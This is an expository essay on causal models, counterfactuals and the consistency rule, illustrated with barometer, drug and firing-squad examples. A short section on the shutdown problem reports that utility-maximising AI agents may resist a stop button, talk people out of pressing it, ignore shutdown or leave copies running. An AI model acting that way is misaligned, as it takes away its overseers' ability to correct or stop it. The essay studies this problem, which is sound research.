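# Setting a Variable to a Value It May Already Have: Counterfactual and Ordinary Interventions in Causal Models and Shutdown Problems

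## Observing a variable, setting it, and asking what would have happened

A causal model describes mathematically what depends on what in a system, such as a patient, an economy or a machine. Statisticians and economists use causal models to predict the results of actions nobody has taken yet. Philosophers use them to give an exact meaning to sentences of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened". The tradition goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and its best-known living proponent is the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

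People easily confuse three uses of such a model: observing that a variable has a certain value, setting it to that value, and asking of a past case what would have happened had the variable been set differently. These often give different answers, and explaining the differences takes care when the variable may already have the value one sets it to. This situation arises in medical statistics, philosophers' puzzles about firing squads, and proposals for AI systems that people can switch off.

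### A barometer, air pressure and a storm

Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings storms, but the needle does not affect the weather. Philosophers have used this example for decades, and Woodward (2007) uses it in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* to distinguish observing from intervening.

Some invented numbers make the separation easier to see. Suppose that out of 100 days the pressure is low on 20, that 15 of those 20 days bring a storm, and that no other day does. Write 1 for low pressure, for a low reading and for a storm, and 0 for their absence. Then the equations are:

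- Pressure = U₁
- Reading = Pressure
- Storm = Pressure × U₂

U₁ and U₂ are background factors, which stand for everything the model does not explain. U₁ equals 1 on 20 percent of days. U₂ covers whatever else a storm needs, such as humidity, and equals 1 with probability 0.75, independently of U₁. A structural causal model consists of a set of equations like this, one per variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors. The equations have a direction, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. As long as no variable is a cause of itself through some loop, the background factors determine the value of everything else. A "case", here a single day, is therefore one assignment of values to the background factors.

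Someone who sees a low reading on the barometer should expect a storm with probability 15/20, or 0.75. If someone instead holds the needle at "low" every morning, we represent this by replacing the equation for Reading with Reading = 1 and leaving the other two equations unchanged. Storms still come on the same 15 days in 100, so the probability of a storm is 0.15, as it would be if someone held the needle at "high".

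Woodward makes the same point about the English sentence "If the reading were low, a storm would occur." The sentence is true if one reasons back from the reading to the pressure and then forward to the storm, but false if someone has set the reading, because the reading then carries no information about the pressure.

Lowering the air pressure would make the needle fall, and a storm might well follow, but this wouldn't tell us whether needles cause storms. Woodward therefore requires that an intervention on X affect Y only through X, if it affects Y at all. Letting a randomizing device set the needle would meet this requirement. The idea of representing an action by changing an equation is older than the present terminology. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, in their textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics*, credit it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and note that in 1960 Strotz and Wold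 advocated "wiping out" the equation for the variable in question.

### Definitions and notation

Let u be an assignment of values to all the background factors, and let P(u) be its probability. Let Y(u) be the value Y takes under u with the original equations, and let Y_x(u) be the value it takes under u when X = x replaces the equation for X.

Conditioning, written P(Y | X=x), gives the distribution of Y among the cases in which X has the value x, and leaves the equations unchanged. Ordinary setting, written P(Y | do(X=x)) in Pearl's notation, replaces the equation for X with X=x in every case and averages over all of them. Counterfactual setting makes the same replacement but keeps the background factors of the actual case. The resulting value of Y is written Y_x.

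If one knew the background factors of the actual case completely, Y_x would be a single value with no probability about it. Usually one knows only some piece of evidence, e, such as that it did not rain or that the patient died, and has to average over the cases that fit the evidence. Written as sums:

- P(Y=y | X=x) adds up P(u | X=x) over the cases in which Y(u) = y.
- P(Y=y | do(X=x)) adds up P(u) over the cases in which Y_x(u) = y.
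- P(Y_x=y | e) adds up P(u | e) over the cases in which Y_x(u) = y.

So conditioning changes the weights of the cases, ordinary setting changes an equation, and a counterfactual changes both. If there is no evidence e, the counterfactual sum and the sum for ordinary setting are the same sum. Ordinary setting is, in other words, the average of the counterfactual results over all cases, and the two come apart only when one knows something about the particular case. (Where X already equals x in a case, putting X = x in place of its equation leaves Y as it was, a rule that the medical example below relies on.)

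It also matters which world the evidence comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a patient who did not recover. If doctors intervened to give her a drug and then saw that she did not recover, the probability that she recovered, given the intervention and the observation, is trivially zero, because the observation comes from the world in which they intervened. Suppose instead that we know only that she did not recover, and we ask whether she would have recovered with the drug. The answer is no longer trivial, because her failure to recover makes it less likely that she took the drug and more likely that she has a weak immune system, and both affect the probability that she would have recovered.

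### The three steps of a counterfactual

Pearl's recipe for computing a counterfactual has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. One infers what one can about the background factors from what happened, then replaces one equation, then recomputes. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, works through them on a fire that needs both oxygen and a struck match:

- Fire = Oxygen × Match

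In the version with the simplest numbers, two independent fair coins decide whether there is oxygen in the room and whether someone strikes a match. A fire breaks out in one of the four equally likely cases, the one with both oxygen and a struck match. We learn that there was no fire and ask how likely a fire would have been had someone struck a match.

The evidence rules out the case with both oxygen and a match. The remaining cases are oxygen alone, a match alone, and neither, each now with probability 1/3. Next, we replace the equation for Match with Match = 1 and leave oxygen as it was in each case. Fire then occurs only in the case with oxygen, so its probability is 1/3. Ordinary setting gives 1/2, because with a match certain, fire depends on the fair coin for oxygen, about which nobody has learned anything.

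Pearl calls the 1/3 a "probability of sufficiency", which he defines as conditional on there having been neither a fire nor a match. But the 1/3 is conditional only on the absence of fire. If we also know that nobody struck a match, two cases remain, oxygen alone and neither, and the answer goes back up to 1/2. A counterfactual probability therefore means little unless we specify what is known about the case.

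Pearl then links the coins so that the match is struck exactly when there is oxygen. Each still happens half the time. Anyone who observes a struck match can now be sure of a fire, because there must also be oxygen. Setting the match to "struck" still gives a fire half the time, because doing so does not affect the oxygen. If there was no fire, there was no oxygen, so striking the match could not have started a fire.

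| Probability of fire | Independent coins | Linked coins |
|---|---|---|
| On observing a struck match | 1/2 | 1 |
| On setting the match to "struck" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Had someone struck a match, given that there was no fire | 1/3 | 0 |

With linked coins the same model gives 1, 1/2 and 0 for what sounds in casual speech like one question.

A guessing game, also from Pearl, shows why an average over cases does not determine what would have happened in a single case. A player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin toss correctly and loses a dollar for guessing wrong. Setting the guess to "heads" gives a 50 percent chance of winning, and so does setting it to "tails", so under ordinary setting the guess makes no difference. But a player who guessed heads and won knows that the coin landed heads, and therefore that she would have lost had she guessed tails. The counterfactual keeps the result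 of the toss fixed while changing the guess. Ordinary setting averages over games in which the coin lands heads and games in which it lands tails. Switching the guess from "heads" to "tails" turns a win into a loss in half of the games and a loss into a win in the other half, so the effects cancel in the average.

### What experiments cannot settle

A good experiment is enough to compute the effect of an ordinary intervention. A counterfactual keeps one case fixed, so computing it also requires the equations themselves and the distribution of the background factors, which data may not determine.

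In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man called Ted was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like him, 11 percent of those exposed get the disease, as do 6 percent of those not exposed. To work out whether Ted would have stayed healthy without the exposure, we can sort people into four types: those who get cancer whether or not they are exposed, those who never get it, those who get it only if exposed, and those who get it only if not exposed. One distribution that fits the data has 6 percent who get it regardless, 5 percent who get it only if exposed, and 89 percent who never get it. Since Ted was exposed and fell ill, he must belong to one of the first two groups, and the chance that asbestos made the difference is 5/11, or about 0.45. Another distribution has nobody who gets it regardless, 11 percent who get it only if exposed, 6 percent who get it only if not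 exposed, and 83 percent who never get it, which makes the chance 1. Both distributions predict the same percentages in any trial, however large. American civil courts ask whether Ted would more probably than not have escaped the disease without the exposure, and a court could not decide that from these figures alone.

Ted's case is typical. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that observations almost always leave the results of setting a variable undetermined, and that those results almost always leave counterfactuals undetermined. Further assumptions can narrow these gaps. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) reports that some statisticians object to combining what happened under one setting with what would have happened under an incompatible one, because this rests on assumptions that no experiment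 could test, even in principle. The objection has little force against an example whose author stipulates the equations, but much more against anyone who has to estimate a counterfactual from data.

### Huber's thesis that setting is a kind of conditioning

Textbooks usually present conditioning on a variable and setting it as different in kind. *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities* (Hausman 2010) gives the standard contrast, that conditioning takes the probability distribution as given while intervening changes it. *Intervening is Conditioning* (Huber 2024) argues that probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities, provided one conditions on everything one has learned.

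His point concerns evidence. A person who holds the needle down knows more than that the reading is low. She knows that somebody made it low, and that the background is still whatever it was before. Conditioning on the whole of this gives, for the probability of Y=y after setting X to x,

- the sum over all u of P(Y=y | X=x, u) × P(u),

while plain conditioning on X=x comes to

- the sum over all u of P(Y=y | X=x, u) × P(u | X=x).

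The two formulas differ only in the last factor. Observing a low reading makes low-pressure days more probable, while setting the reading low leaves the probability of each day unchanged.

The formula can use the direct causes of X in place of the full background, which makes it easy to apply to the barometer. If the needle sometimes sticks, low readings can also occur at high pressure. Given a low reading, the chance of a storm is 0.75 at low pressure and 0 at high pressure. Low pressure has weight 0.2 and high pressure has weight 0.8, so the weighted sum is 0.15, the same result as replacing the equation.

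In a structural causal model, the background factors u determine the value of X. If that value is not x, then "X=x and u" has probability zero, and the usual definition of a conditional probability divides zero by zero. Huber mentions this problem and reasonably remarks that one can always consult the causal model instead. These are exactly the cases in which setting X to x changes something, and in them the probability has to be calculated from the model's equations.

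So the thesis seems to change how we classify the operation but not how we calculate its result. The probability of a storm after someone forces the needle down is 0.15 on either description. Huber makes the stronger claim that causal inference becomes possible without assuming any particular causal model, once we have sorted the variables into background factors and the rest. It is hard to see how this could work if only a model can supply the terms that carry the causal information. The formula also doesn't cover counterfactuals about a known case, which would require replacing Huber's P(u) with P(u | e).

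### Expected utility and the shutdown problem

The thesis matters more in decision theory. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Decision theorists disagree about whether to use the probability of the outcome on observing the action or on setting it.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 percent of days, but cannot feel it. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines. Eating a banana has a utility of 1 for her, and a migraine has a utility of −20. If she conditions on eating a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 and her expected utility is about −12. If she conditions on not eating one, her expected utility is about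 −2.4. Evidential decision theory uses these figures, so it favours not eating the banana. If she instead treats her action as setting the variable, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 whatever she does, and her expected utility is −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without. She should therefore eat the banana according to causal decision theory, which uses this second calculation.

Huber treats the causal calculation as a special case of the evidential one. Cheryl's full evidence often includes the fact that she is causing herself to eat the banana, in which case eating it is no longer a sign of a deficiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that the two calculations agree if Cheryl knows she is intervening. The dispute is then about whether a deliberating agent always knows that she is intervening.

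The shutdown problem arises for agents that choose whatever action has the highest expected utility. Such an agent should stop when someone presses its stop button, and should neither prevent the press nor cause it. An ordinary utility function does not ensure this. If the agent expects more utility from continuing than from stopping, it has a reason to disable the button or talk people out of using it. If it expects more from stopping, it has a reason to get someone to press the button. Carey cites Soares and colleagues (2015) as having shown, in toy models, that certain goals would give an AI system an incentive to avoid being shut down. He adds that a system might ignore the shutdown instruction, exert undue influence on whether people give it, or leave copies of itself running afterwards. One natural fix is to give the agent a separate utility function for the case in which someone presses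 the button. The designer then has to decide whether that case means that the agent observes a press or that the calculation sets the button to "pressed".

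## A medical treatment: the change comes only from those who would have gone untreated

A hospital is a simpler example than a stop button, because an agent may want to influence whether anyone presses the button. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them mild cases and half severe. Its doctors give a drug mostly to those who need it most, so 20 percent of the mild patients and 80 percent of the severe ones get it. The drug raises the probability of recovery from 0.7 to 0.9 for mild patients and from 0.2 to 0.5 for severe ones. Among patients of equal severity, who gets the drug is unrelated to who would have recovered without it.

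With these invented numbers, the expected recoveries are:

| Patients | Number | Recoveries in fact | If everyone took the drug | If nobody took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 200 | 80 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 280 | 360 | 280 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 590 | 700 | 450 |

Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 290 (58 percent) recovered, and of the 500 who did not, 300 (60 percent) recovered. Giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate to 70 percent, and withholding it from everyone would lower the rate to 45 percent. The drug therefore helps, even though the patients who took it recovered slightly less often. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because most of the people who take the drug are severely ill.

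For the treated patients, the column for what happened and the column for "everyone took the drug" contain the same numbers, because requiring them to take a drug they already took changes nothing.

### The no-op rule and its proof

In general, if X(u) = x, then Y_x(u) = Y(u), so setting X to a value it already has leaves Y unchanged. A convenient name for this is the "no-op rule", after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

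To prove it, we take a single case u in which X equals x under the original equations, and replace the equation for X with X = x. The original values of all the variables satisfy the new equation because X was already x. They also satisfy the other equations, which haven't changed. So the original values are a solution of the new system.

We still have to show that there is no other solution. An acyclic model has no causal loops, so we can order its variables with causes before their effects. If we start from the background factors and solve the equations in this order, each equation gives exactly one value. The new system therefore has only one solution, the old list of values, so Y keeps its value.

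A single patient illustrates the proof. Let U₁ determine whether she is severely ill, and let U₂ and U₃ be random numbers between 0 and 1. She gets the drug if U₂ is below 0.2 (for a mild case) or 0.8 (for a severe one), and she recovers if U₃ is below the recovery probability for her severity and treatment. Suppose she is severely ill, with U₂ = 0.35 and U₃ = 0.41. She gets the drug because 0.35 is below 0.8, and she recovers because 0.41 is below 0.5, the recovery probability for a severe case with the drug. If we replace the equation for the drug with Drug = 1, the equation for recovery has the same inputs as before, so she still recovers. If we replace it with Drug = 0, her recovery probability falls to 0.2, and she does not recover.

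The replacement is harmless because the equation for recovery depends on whether she takes the drug, not why she takes it. The rule doesn't guarantee this if someone makes another intervention or if the way the variable is set has effects of its own, as the firing squad in the next example shows.

### Where the extra recoveries come from

The rule turns a statement about single cases into one about averages. P(Y=y | do(X=x)) is the total probability of the cases in which Y_x(u) = y, which we can also write as P(Y_x=y). Let us sort these cases by whether X would have equalled x anyway. Where it would have, we can write Y(u) in place of Y_x(u), and those cases together have probability P(X=x, Y=y), which is an ordinary observable quantity. Where it would not have, we have to keep Y_x. Writing each part as the size of a group times the rate within it, and leaving out the "=y", we get:

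- P(Y_x) = P(X=x) × P(Y | X=x) + P(X≠x) × P(Y_x | X≠x)

For the drug, this is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.70. The 0.82 is the rate at which the untreated patients would have recovered on the drug. It equals 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, because four fifths of those patients are mild cases.

Without any intervention, recovery is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.59. The term for the treated patients is the same in both sums and cancels when we subtract, which leaves

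- P(Y_x) − P(Y) = P(X≠x) × [P(Y_x | X≠x) − P(Y | X≠x)],

or 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.60) = 0.11. All of the 110 additional recoveries are among patients who would have gone untreated, 80 of them mild cases and 30 severe.

Withholding the drug from everyone changes nothing for the untreated. Recovery among the treated falls from 0.58 to 0.30, which lowers recovery in the whole hospital by 0.14. The difference between treating everyone and treating no one is therefore 0.25, the sum of 0.11 and 0.14. But a hospital considering extending the drug to all its patients should expect recovery to rise by only 0.11, because half of them already take it.

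The 0.82 needs justification because nobody has seen the untreated patients take the drug. Among the mild patients, treatment is unrelated to prospects, so those who went untreated would have done as well on the drug as those who took it. By the no-op rule, the treated patients' results on the drug are the results they actually had, so the rate among all mild patients would be 0.9. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for the severe patients. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins list the conditions for this kind of inference. Exchangeability means that treated and untreated patients of equal severity would have fared alike under the same treatment. Positivity means that every such group includes both treated and untreated patients. Consistency is their name for the no-op rule, which they present in two steps, first defining the counterfactual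 outcome and then linking it to the data.

We can also get the 0.82 without a record of how ill the patients were. Suppose that in a randomized trial on similar patients, 70 percent recover on the drug. The hospital's records show that half of its patients take the drug and that 58 percent of those recover. Then the untreated patients would have recovered at a rate of (0.70 − 0.5 × 0.58) / 0.5 = 0.82 had they taken the drug. A trial and ordinary records are therefore enough to determine this counterfactual about people who did not take the drug.

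The rates in the table do not determine which patients the drug would have saved. In the model above, a single random number U₃ governs recovery with and without the drug, so the drug never harms anyone, and extending it saves exactly the expected 110. We could instead give each patient two independent numbers, one that applies if she takes the drug and one that applies if she does not. Every rate in the table would stay the same, but extending the drug would now save 148 people and prevent 38 others from recovering. As with Ted and the asbestos, no trial could distinguish the two models. The rule holds in both, and the 500 patients who were already taking the drug fare exactly as before.

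Even without a trial or any information about severity, the decomposition limits what the recovery rate could be if everyone took the drug. The rate at which the untreated patients would recover on the drug is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the overall recovery rate must lie between 0.29 and 0.79. The current rate is 0.59, so on this evidence, extending the drug to everyone could lead to anything from 300 fewer recoveries to 200 more.

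### Why observing and setting still give different answers

Setting the treatment changes nothing for any patient who already takes it, yet P(Y | X=x) is 0.58 and P(Y | do(X=x)) is 0.70, because the two probabilities are averages over different people. P(Y | X=x) covers only the 500 patients who took the drug. For them, the rule guarantees that the actual and counterfactual recovery rates agree, so P(Y_x | X=x) is also 0.58. Ordinary setting also includes the 500 patients who did not take the drug, most of whom are mild cases.

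The recovery rates on the drug, 0.9 for mild cases and 0.5 for severe ones, are the same in both calculations, but the weights differ. Among those who took the drug, mild cases have weight 0.2 and severe ones 0.8, which gives an overall recovery rate of 0.58. Among all patients, each has weight 0.5, which gives 0.70. This is the same difference between P(u | X=x) and P(u) that we saw when applying Huber's formula to the barometer.

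The decomposition also gives the exact size of the gap:

- P(Y | do(X=x)) − P(Y | X=x) = P(X≠x) × [P(Y_x | X≠x) − P(Y | X=x)]

In this example, the gap between the recovery rate of the treated and the rate if everyone were treated is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.58) = 0.12. (The earlier 0.11 compared treating everyone with what happens now.) There is no gap if everyone already has X = x, or if those who don't would do just as well under it as those who do. A trial that assigns treatment by coin toss makes the two groups alike on average, so the observed rates directly show the effect of setting the treatment.

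The gap also cannot be larger than P(X≠x). If 99 percent of patients took the drug, their recovery rate would be within one percentage point of the rate with everyone on it, however the doctors chose them. If only 1 percent took it, we could learn almost nothing from their recovery rate about what the drug would do for the rest. A stop button that people hardly ever press is like the drug that hardly anyone takes. The same decomposition will apply to an agent's utility when its designers score the agent on what people might have wanted.

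Doctors often also want to know what the drug did for the people who took it. Their recovery rate was 0.58 and would have been 0.30 without the drug, so the drug added 0.28. The untreated patients recovered at a rate of 0.60 because they were healthier to begin with. Comparing 0.58 with 0.60 therefore combines the drug's benefit of 0.28 with the treated patients' disadvantage of 0.30, which gives the difference of −0.02 that made the drug look harmful.

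### Consistency, composition and closest worlds

Several fields arrived at the no-op rule and named it differently. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) credits the "consistency condition" to Robins, who stated it in 1987 in his work on medical treatments. David Galles and Judea Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), call a slightly more general version "composition". It allows for the possibility that someone has already set another variable. If setting X to x would make W equal to w, then setting X to x and also setting W to w has the same result as setting X alone:

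- If W_x(u) = w and Y_x(u) = y, then Y_xw(u) = y.

If X is not set, this is the no-op rule for W. For example, if striking a match in a certain room would start a fire, then striking the match and also setting the fire to "burning" would trigger the same alarms as striking the match alone.

Galles and Pearl proved that composition and "effectiveness", the axiom that a variable set to x has the value x, are together sound and complete for acyclic models. This means that everything derivable from the axioms is true in all such models (soundness), and everything true in all such models is derivable from the axioms (completeness). In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found that their proof also relied on axioms containing "or" and "not", which their formal language could not express. He supplied a richer language and a full list of axioms, including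 composition. Logicians had already met composition in work on default reasoning, where it is called "cautious monotonicity", as *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) notes.

Halpern also studied models with feedback, such as supply and demand, or populations of rabbits and wolves. These can have several solutions or none, and here the uniqueness step of the proof can fail. A small example needs three variables, each 0 or 1:

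- W = Y
- Z = Y
- Y = Z if W is 1, and Y = 1 − Z if W is 0

The only solution has all three variables equal to 1. If we set W to 1, its actual value, its equation drops out, leaving Y = Z and Z = Y. The old values still solve these equations, but so do Y = 0 and Z = 0. The composition axiom Halpern adopts for models with feedback therefore guarantees only that some solution keeps the old values. He remarks that a version about all solutions is also valid, but the three equations above are a counterexample. He also suggests that we can read a model with feedback as shorthand for one with a separate variable for each moment, in which every value depends only on earlier ones. The loops then disappear, and the no-op rule holds again for each dated variable.

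In philosophy, the rule follows from David Lewis's 1973 account of counterfactuals. For Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. He stipulates that no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself. So if A is in fact true, the most similar world is our own, and the sentence is true exactly if B is true. In a causal model, the rule follows instead from how equations work.

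Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, explains that this principle separates counterfactuals from claims about what normally happens. The severely ill patient described above took the drug and recovered, so the counterfactual "if she took the drug, she would recover" is true. It doesn't follow that severely ill patients normally recover on the drug, and in this hospital only half do.

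### Is the rule an assumption or a theorem?

Many statisticians work with "potential outcomes" instead of equations. They start from two quantities for each patient, her outcome with the treatment and her outcome without it, and treat both as given. Nothing in that starting point forces the outcome that doctors record to equal either of them. The link has to come in as an assumption, which *Regression and Causality* (2020) writes, for a treatment A that is 0 or 1, as

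- Y = A × Y¹ + (1 − A) × Y⁰.

Here Y¹ is the outcome with the treatment and Y⁰ the outcome without it, so the formula selects the one that matches whether the patient was treated. *Regression and Causality* warns that this can fail if the treatment is vague. For example, being a single parent could mean many different things, so when estimating its effect it is unclear which counterfactual outcome the recorded one should match. Randomized trials have less of this problem because their protocols specify the treatment.

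In 2009 Cole and Frangakis, and separately VanderWeele, proposed refinements to the consistency rule for treatments that come in several versions. VanderWeele separated consistency from what he called treatment-variation irrelevance, the assumption that comparable versions of a treatment would lead to the same outcome. Pearl replied in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010) that the rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no amendment, even where different versions of a treatment have different side effects. He recommended that researchers who worry about side effects put them into the graph or the equations.

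Pearl is right about the mathematics, as the short proof above shows. But a theorem about a model's variables applies to a hospital only if the variables correspond to what the hospital does. Suppose experienced nurses gave the 500 treated patients the drug by infusion, and the hospital can extend it to everyone only by switching to tablets. A model with a single variable "drug" would predict no change for those 500, which could be wrong. Pearl would say the model needs another variable for how patients take the drug. Statisticians who call the rule an assumption would say the assumption failed. Either way, someone has to find out whether tablets work as well as infusions, so the disagreement is mostly about where to write the assumption down.

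A more recent objection is that the rule is too strong. *Distribution-consistency Structural Causal Models* (2024) considers a student who retakes a test after a high score. Under the rule, the student would be predicted to score high again, even though the first score may have been partly luck. The paper proposes that only the probabilities have to match. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) likewise defines consistency as an equality between distributions, and *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) allows for this reading in some cases. The retest seems a weak counterexample, because the rule applies only when the background factors stay the same, and luck can differ on a second test. The weaker version would be enough for the hospital's totals. The decomposition needs the 500 treated patients to recover at a rate of 0.58 when everyone takes the drug, regardless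 of which of them recover.

The decomposition fails when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, which *Regression and Causality* lists as another way for consistency to fail. If the hospital offered a vaccine instead of a drug, vaccinating everyone would also protect people who already had the vaccine, because fewer of those around them would fall ill. The gain would then no longer come only from those who would have gone without. The theorem still holds, since vaccinating one person who already has the vaccine changes nothing. But vaccinating everyone sets a thousand variables at once, and the variables for unvaccinated people change value.

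## A firing squad: values stay the same but a causal link is cut

Setting a variable to the value it already has can still change how that variable would respond to other changes. An example from Pearl shows how. A captain either signals or does not. Two riflemen, A and B, fire if he signals, and the prisoner dies if either of them fires. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a single background factor U decides what the captain does:

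- C = U
- A = C
- B = C
- D = 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise

In the actual case U = 1, so the captain signals, both men fire, and the prisoner dies. Suppose we set A to 1, for instance by having someone stand behind the first rifleman and pull his trigger regardless of the signal. He was going to fire anyway, so by the no-op rule every variable keeps its value, but his equation is now A = 1 instead of A = C. If we also set C to 0, B holds his fire, but A still fires and the prisoner dies. If we had set C to 0 and left A alone, neither man would have fired and the prisoner would have lived.

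| | C | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1 and C set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This case is consistent with the no-op rule, though it may look like an exception. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, points out that the order in which we set different variables makes no difference to the result. We can therefore set C to 0 first. The first rifleman then does not fire, so setting A to 1 changes what he does.

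Composition, the general form of the rule, covers such combinations. If X_z(u) = x, then setting X to x after setting Z to z makes no difference. If we first set B to 0, A is still 1 because B does not affect A, so the prisoner dies whether or not we also set A to 1.

Sometimes the purpose of an intervention is to cut a causal link. Briggs, in *Conditionals*, discusses a woman who misses her flight because her car breaks down, and imagines a cab driver who takes her to the airport whether or not the car works. On a day when the car works, she catches the same flight she would have caught by car. The only difference is that a breakdown could no longer have made her miss it.

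### Nested conditionals and modus ponens

Modus ponens is the inference from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". Causal models were for a long time a theory of conditionals whose second half states the value of a variable. Briggs extended the theory to cases in which the second half is another conditional, and found that modus ponens then fails. Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, adapts the counterexample to a firing squad much like the one above:

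1. If rifleman A fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died.
2. Rifleman A fired.
3. Therefore, if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died.

To evaluate the first sentence, we set A to 1 and then evaluate the inner conditional in the altered model. The prisoner dies when we set C to 0 in that model, so the sentence is true. The second sentence is also true, but the third is false because we evaluate it in the original model, where the prisoner lives if the captain does not signal.

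By the no-op rule, if P is true and Q only concerns the values of variables, setting P to true cannot change whether Q holds. Modus ponens therefore remains valid, as Briggs notes, for conditionals whose second half is not itself a conditional. A nested conditional also depends on the equations, which setting P to true does change.

Doubts about modus ponens are older than this use of causal models. Briggs recounts a 1985 example from Vann McGee. A fisherman has caught an animal that is almost certainly a fish, though it might be a frog. It seems right to accept that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. It also seems right to accept that it is a fish. But if it has lungs, it is more likely to be a frog than a lungfish. In both examples, the outer "if" holds fixed something that the inner "if" would otherwise call into question.

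A theory of conditionals can avoid this result only by accepting another drawback. Many people hear "if P, then if Q, R" as equivalent to "if P and Q, then R", a principle called import–export. The principle holds in causal models for simple cases like the firing squad, where setting A and then C has the same result as setting both together. According to Stern's *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* (2021), McGee showed that a theory with both modus ponens and import–export makes "if P, then Q" true whenever P is false or Q is true.

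Let M be the statement "P is false or Q is true". "If M and P, then Q" is a logical truth, so by import–export "if M, then if P, Q" is one too. Modus ponens then leads from M to "if P, then Q". Modus ponens also gives the converse, because it rules out a true conditional with a true P and a false Q. The conditional is therefore equivalent to M. "If the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" would then be true simply because the captain did signal. Nobody wants this result for counterfactuals, so we have to reject either import–export or modus ponens.

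Vandenburgh keeps modus ponens. To make a statement true, he changes background factors instead of equations, and makes no more changes than necessary. Each rifleman has his own background factor, which can make him fire without a signal. Since A has already fired, nothing needs to change to make "A fired" true. We then evaluate the inner conditional in the original model, where it is false, so the first premise is also false. Fisher (2017) also replies to Briggs's counterexample in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*.

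Vandenburgh's theory has difficulties with other examples. Suppose nobody has fired, and we ask whether B would still not have fired if A had. A could have fired on his own or because of a signal, and in the basic version of the theory a counterfactual is true only if it holds either way. A signal would have made B fire too, so "if A had fired, B would not have" is false in this version, but true by Pearl's method.

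Pearl's answer is the useful one for anyone choosing an action, as an example from Vandenburgh shows. A central banker confuses a correlation with an effect of cutting interest rates if she assumes that, after a cut, the economy would be in the state it is usually in when the bank cuts rates. Vandenburgh also describes a stricter version of his theory, based on work by Hiddleston, that changes as little as possible of what does not depend on the antecedent. On that version only A's own decision counts, and the answer agrees with Pearl's.

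The disagreement seems to be much more about what the English phrase "if A fired" means than about what follows from forcing A to fire. Vandenburgh's framework can represent the person behind the rifleman as an extra background factor that is normally off. Switching it on is a real change, even if A would have fired anyway. A designer makes the same kind of change by replacing an equation in an agent's calculation, for instance by holding a person's wish fixed over time.

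### Lewis's centering assumption

Lewis's 1973 theory doesn't have this problem with modus ponens, because it makes an assumption about our world's similarity to itself, which philosophers call "centering". Modus ponens holds even under weak centering, which requires only that no other world be more similar to ours than ours is. If P is true, our world is among the most similar worlds in which P holds, so anything true in all of those worlds is true in ours.

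The strong form also rules out ties, so "if P were the case, Q would be the case" is true whenever P and Q are both true. This principle is called "conjunction conditionalization".

In acyclic causal models, the no-op rule gives the same result as strong centering for sentences about the values of variables. The results can differ for nested conditionals. Setting A to 1 when it is already 1 takes us to a model with the same values but new equations, whereas Lewis's nearest world is our own, with all its dependencies intact. Briggs reports that Huber proposed a different extension of causal models in 2013 that agrees with Lewis's logic. Stern instead revises a theory of McGee's in which we evaluate sentences at a world under a set of hypotheses, and each "if" adds a hypothesis. "A fired" therefore still applies when we evaluate the inner conditional, even though the nearest world is still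 ours. Stern argues that this accommodates the causal models while keeping weak centering, which he considers self-evident because nothing can be nearer to a world than that world itself.

Strong centering is more controversial. Suppose it rained in Lima on the day of the execution. By conjunction conditionalization, "if rifleman A had fired, it would have rained in Lima" is true, although the shot had nothing to do with the rain. Briggs describes a family of relevant logics, motivated by the idea that we use a conditional to claim a connection between its two parts. On that view, the sentence about Lima is false or at least defective.

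Chance events raise a similar objection. Hiddleston describes a ceremonial cannon that goes off 95 percent of the time when someone lights the fuse. If someone lit the fuse and the cannon went off, the principle implies that the cannon would go off if someone lit the fuse. A critic can answer that it might not have gone off. The objection is clearer with a fair coin, because it seems odd to claim that the coin would have landed heads if tossed merely because it did. The principle also affects Robert Nozick's 1981 definition of knowledge, which requires that the person would believe the proposition if it were true. If the principle is correct, every true belief meets this condition, even a lucky guess.

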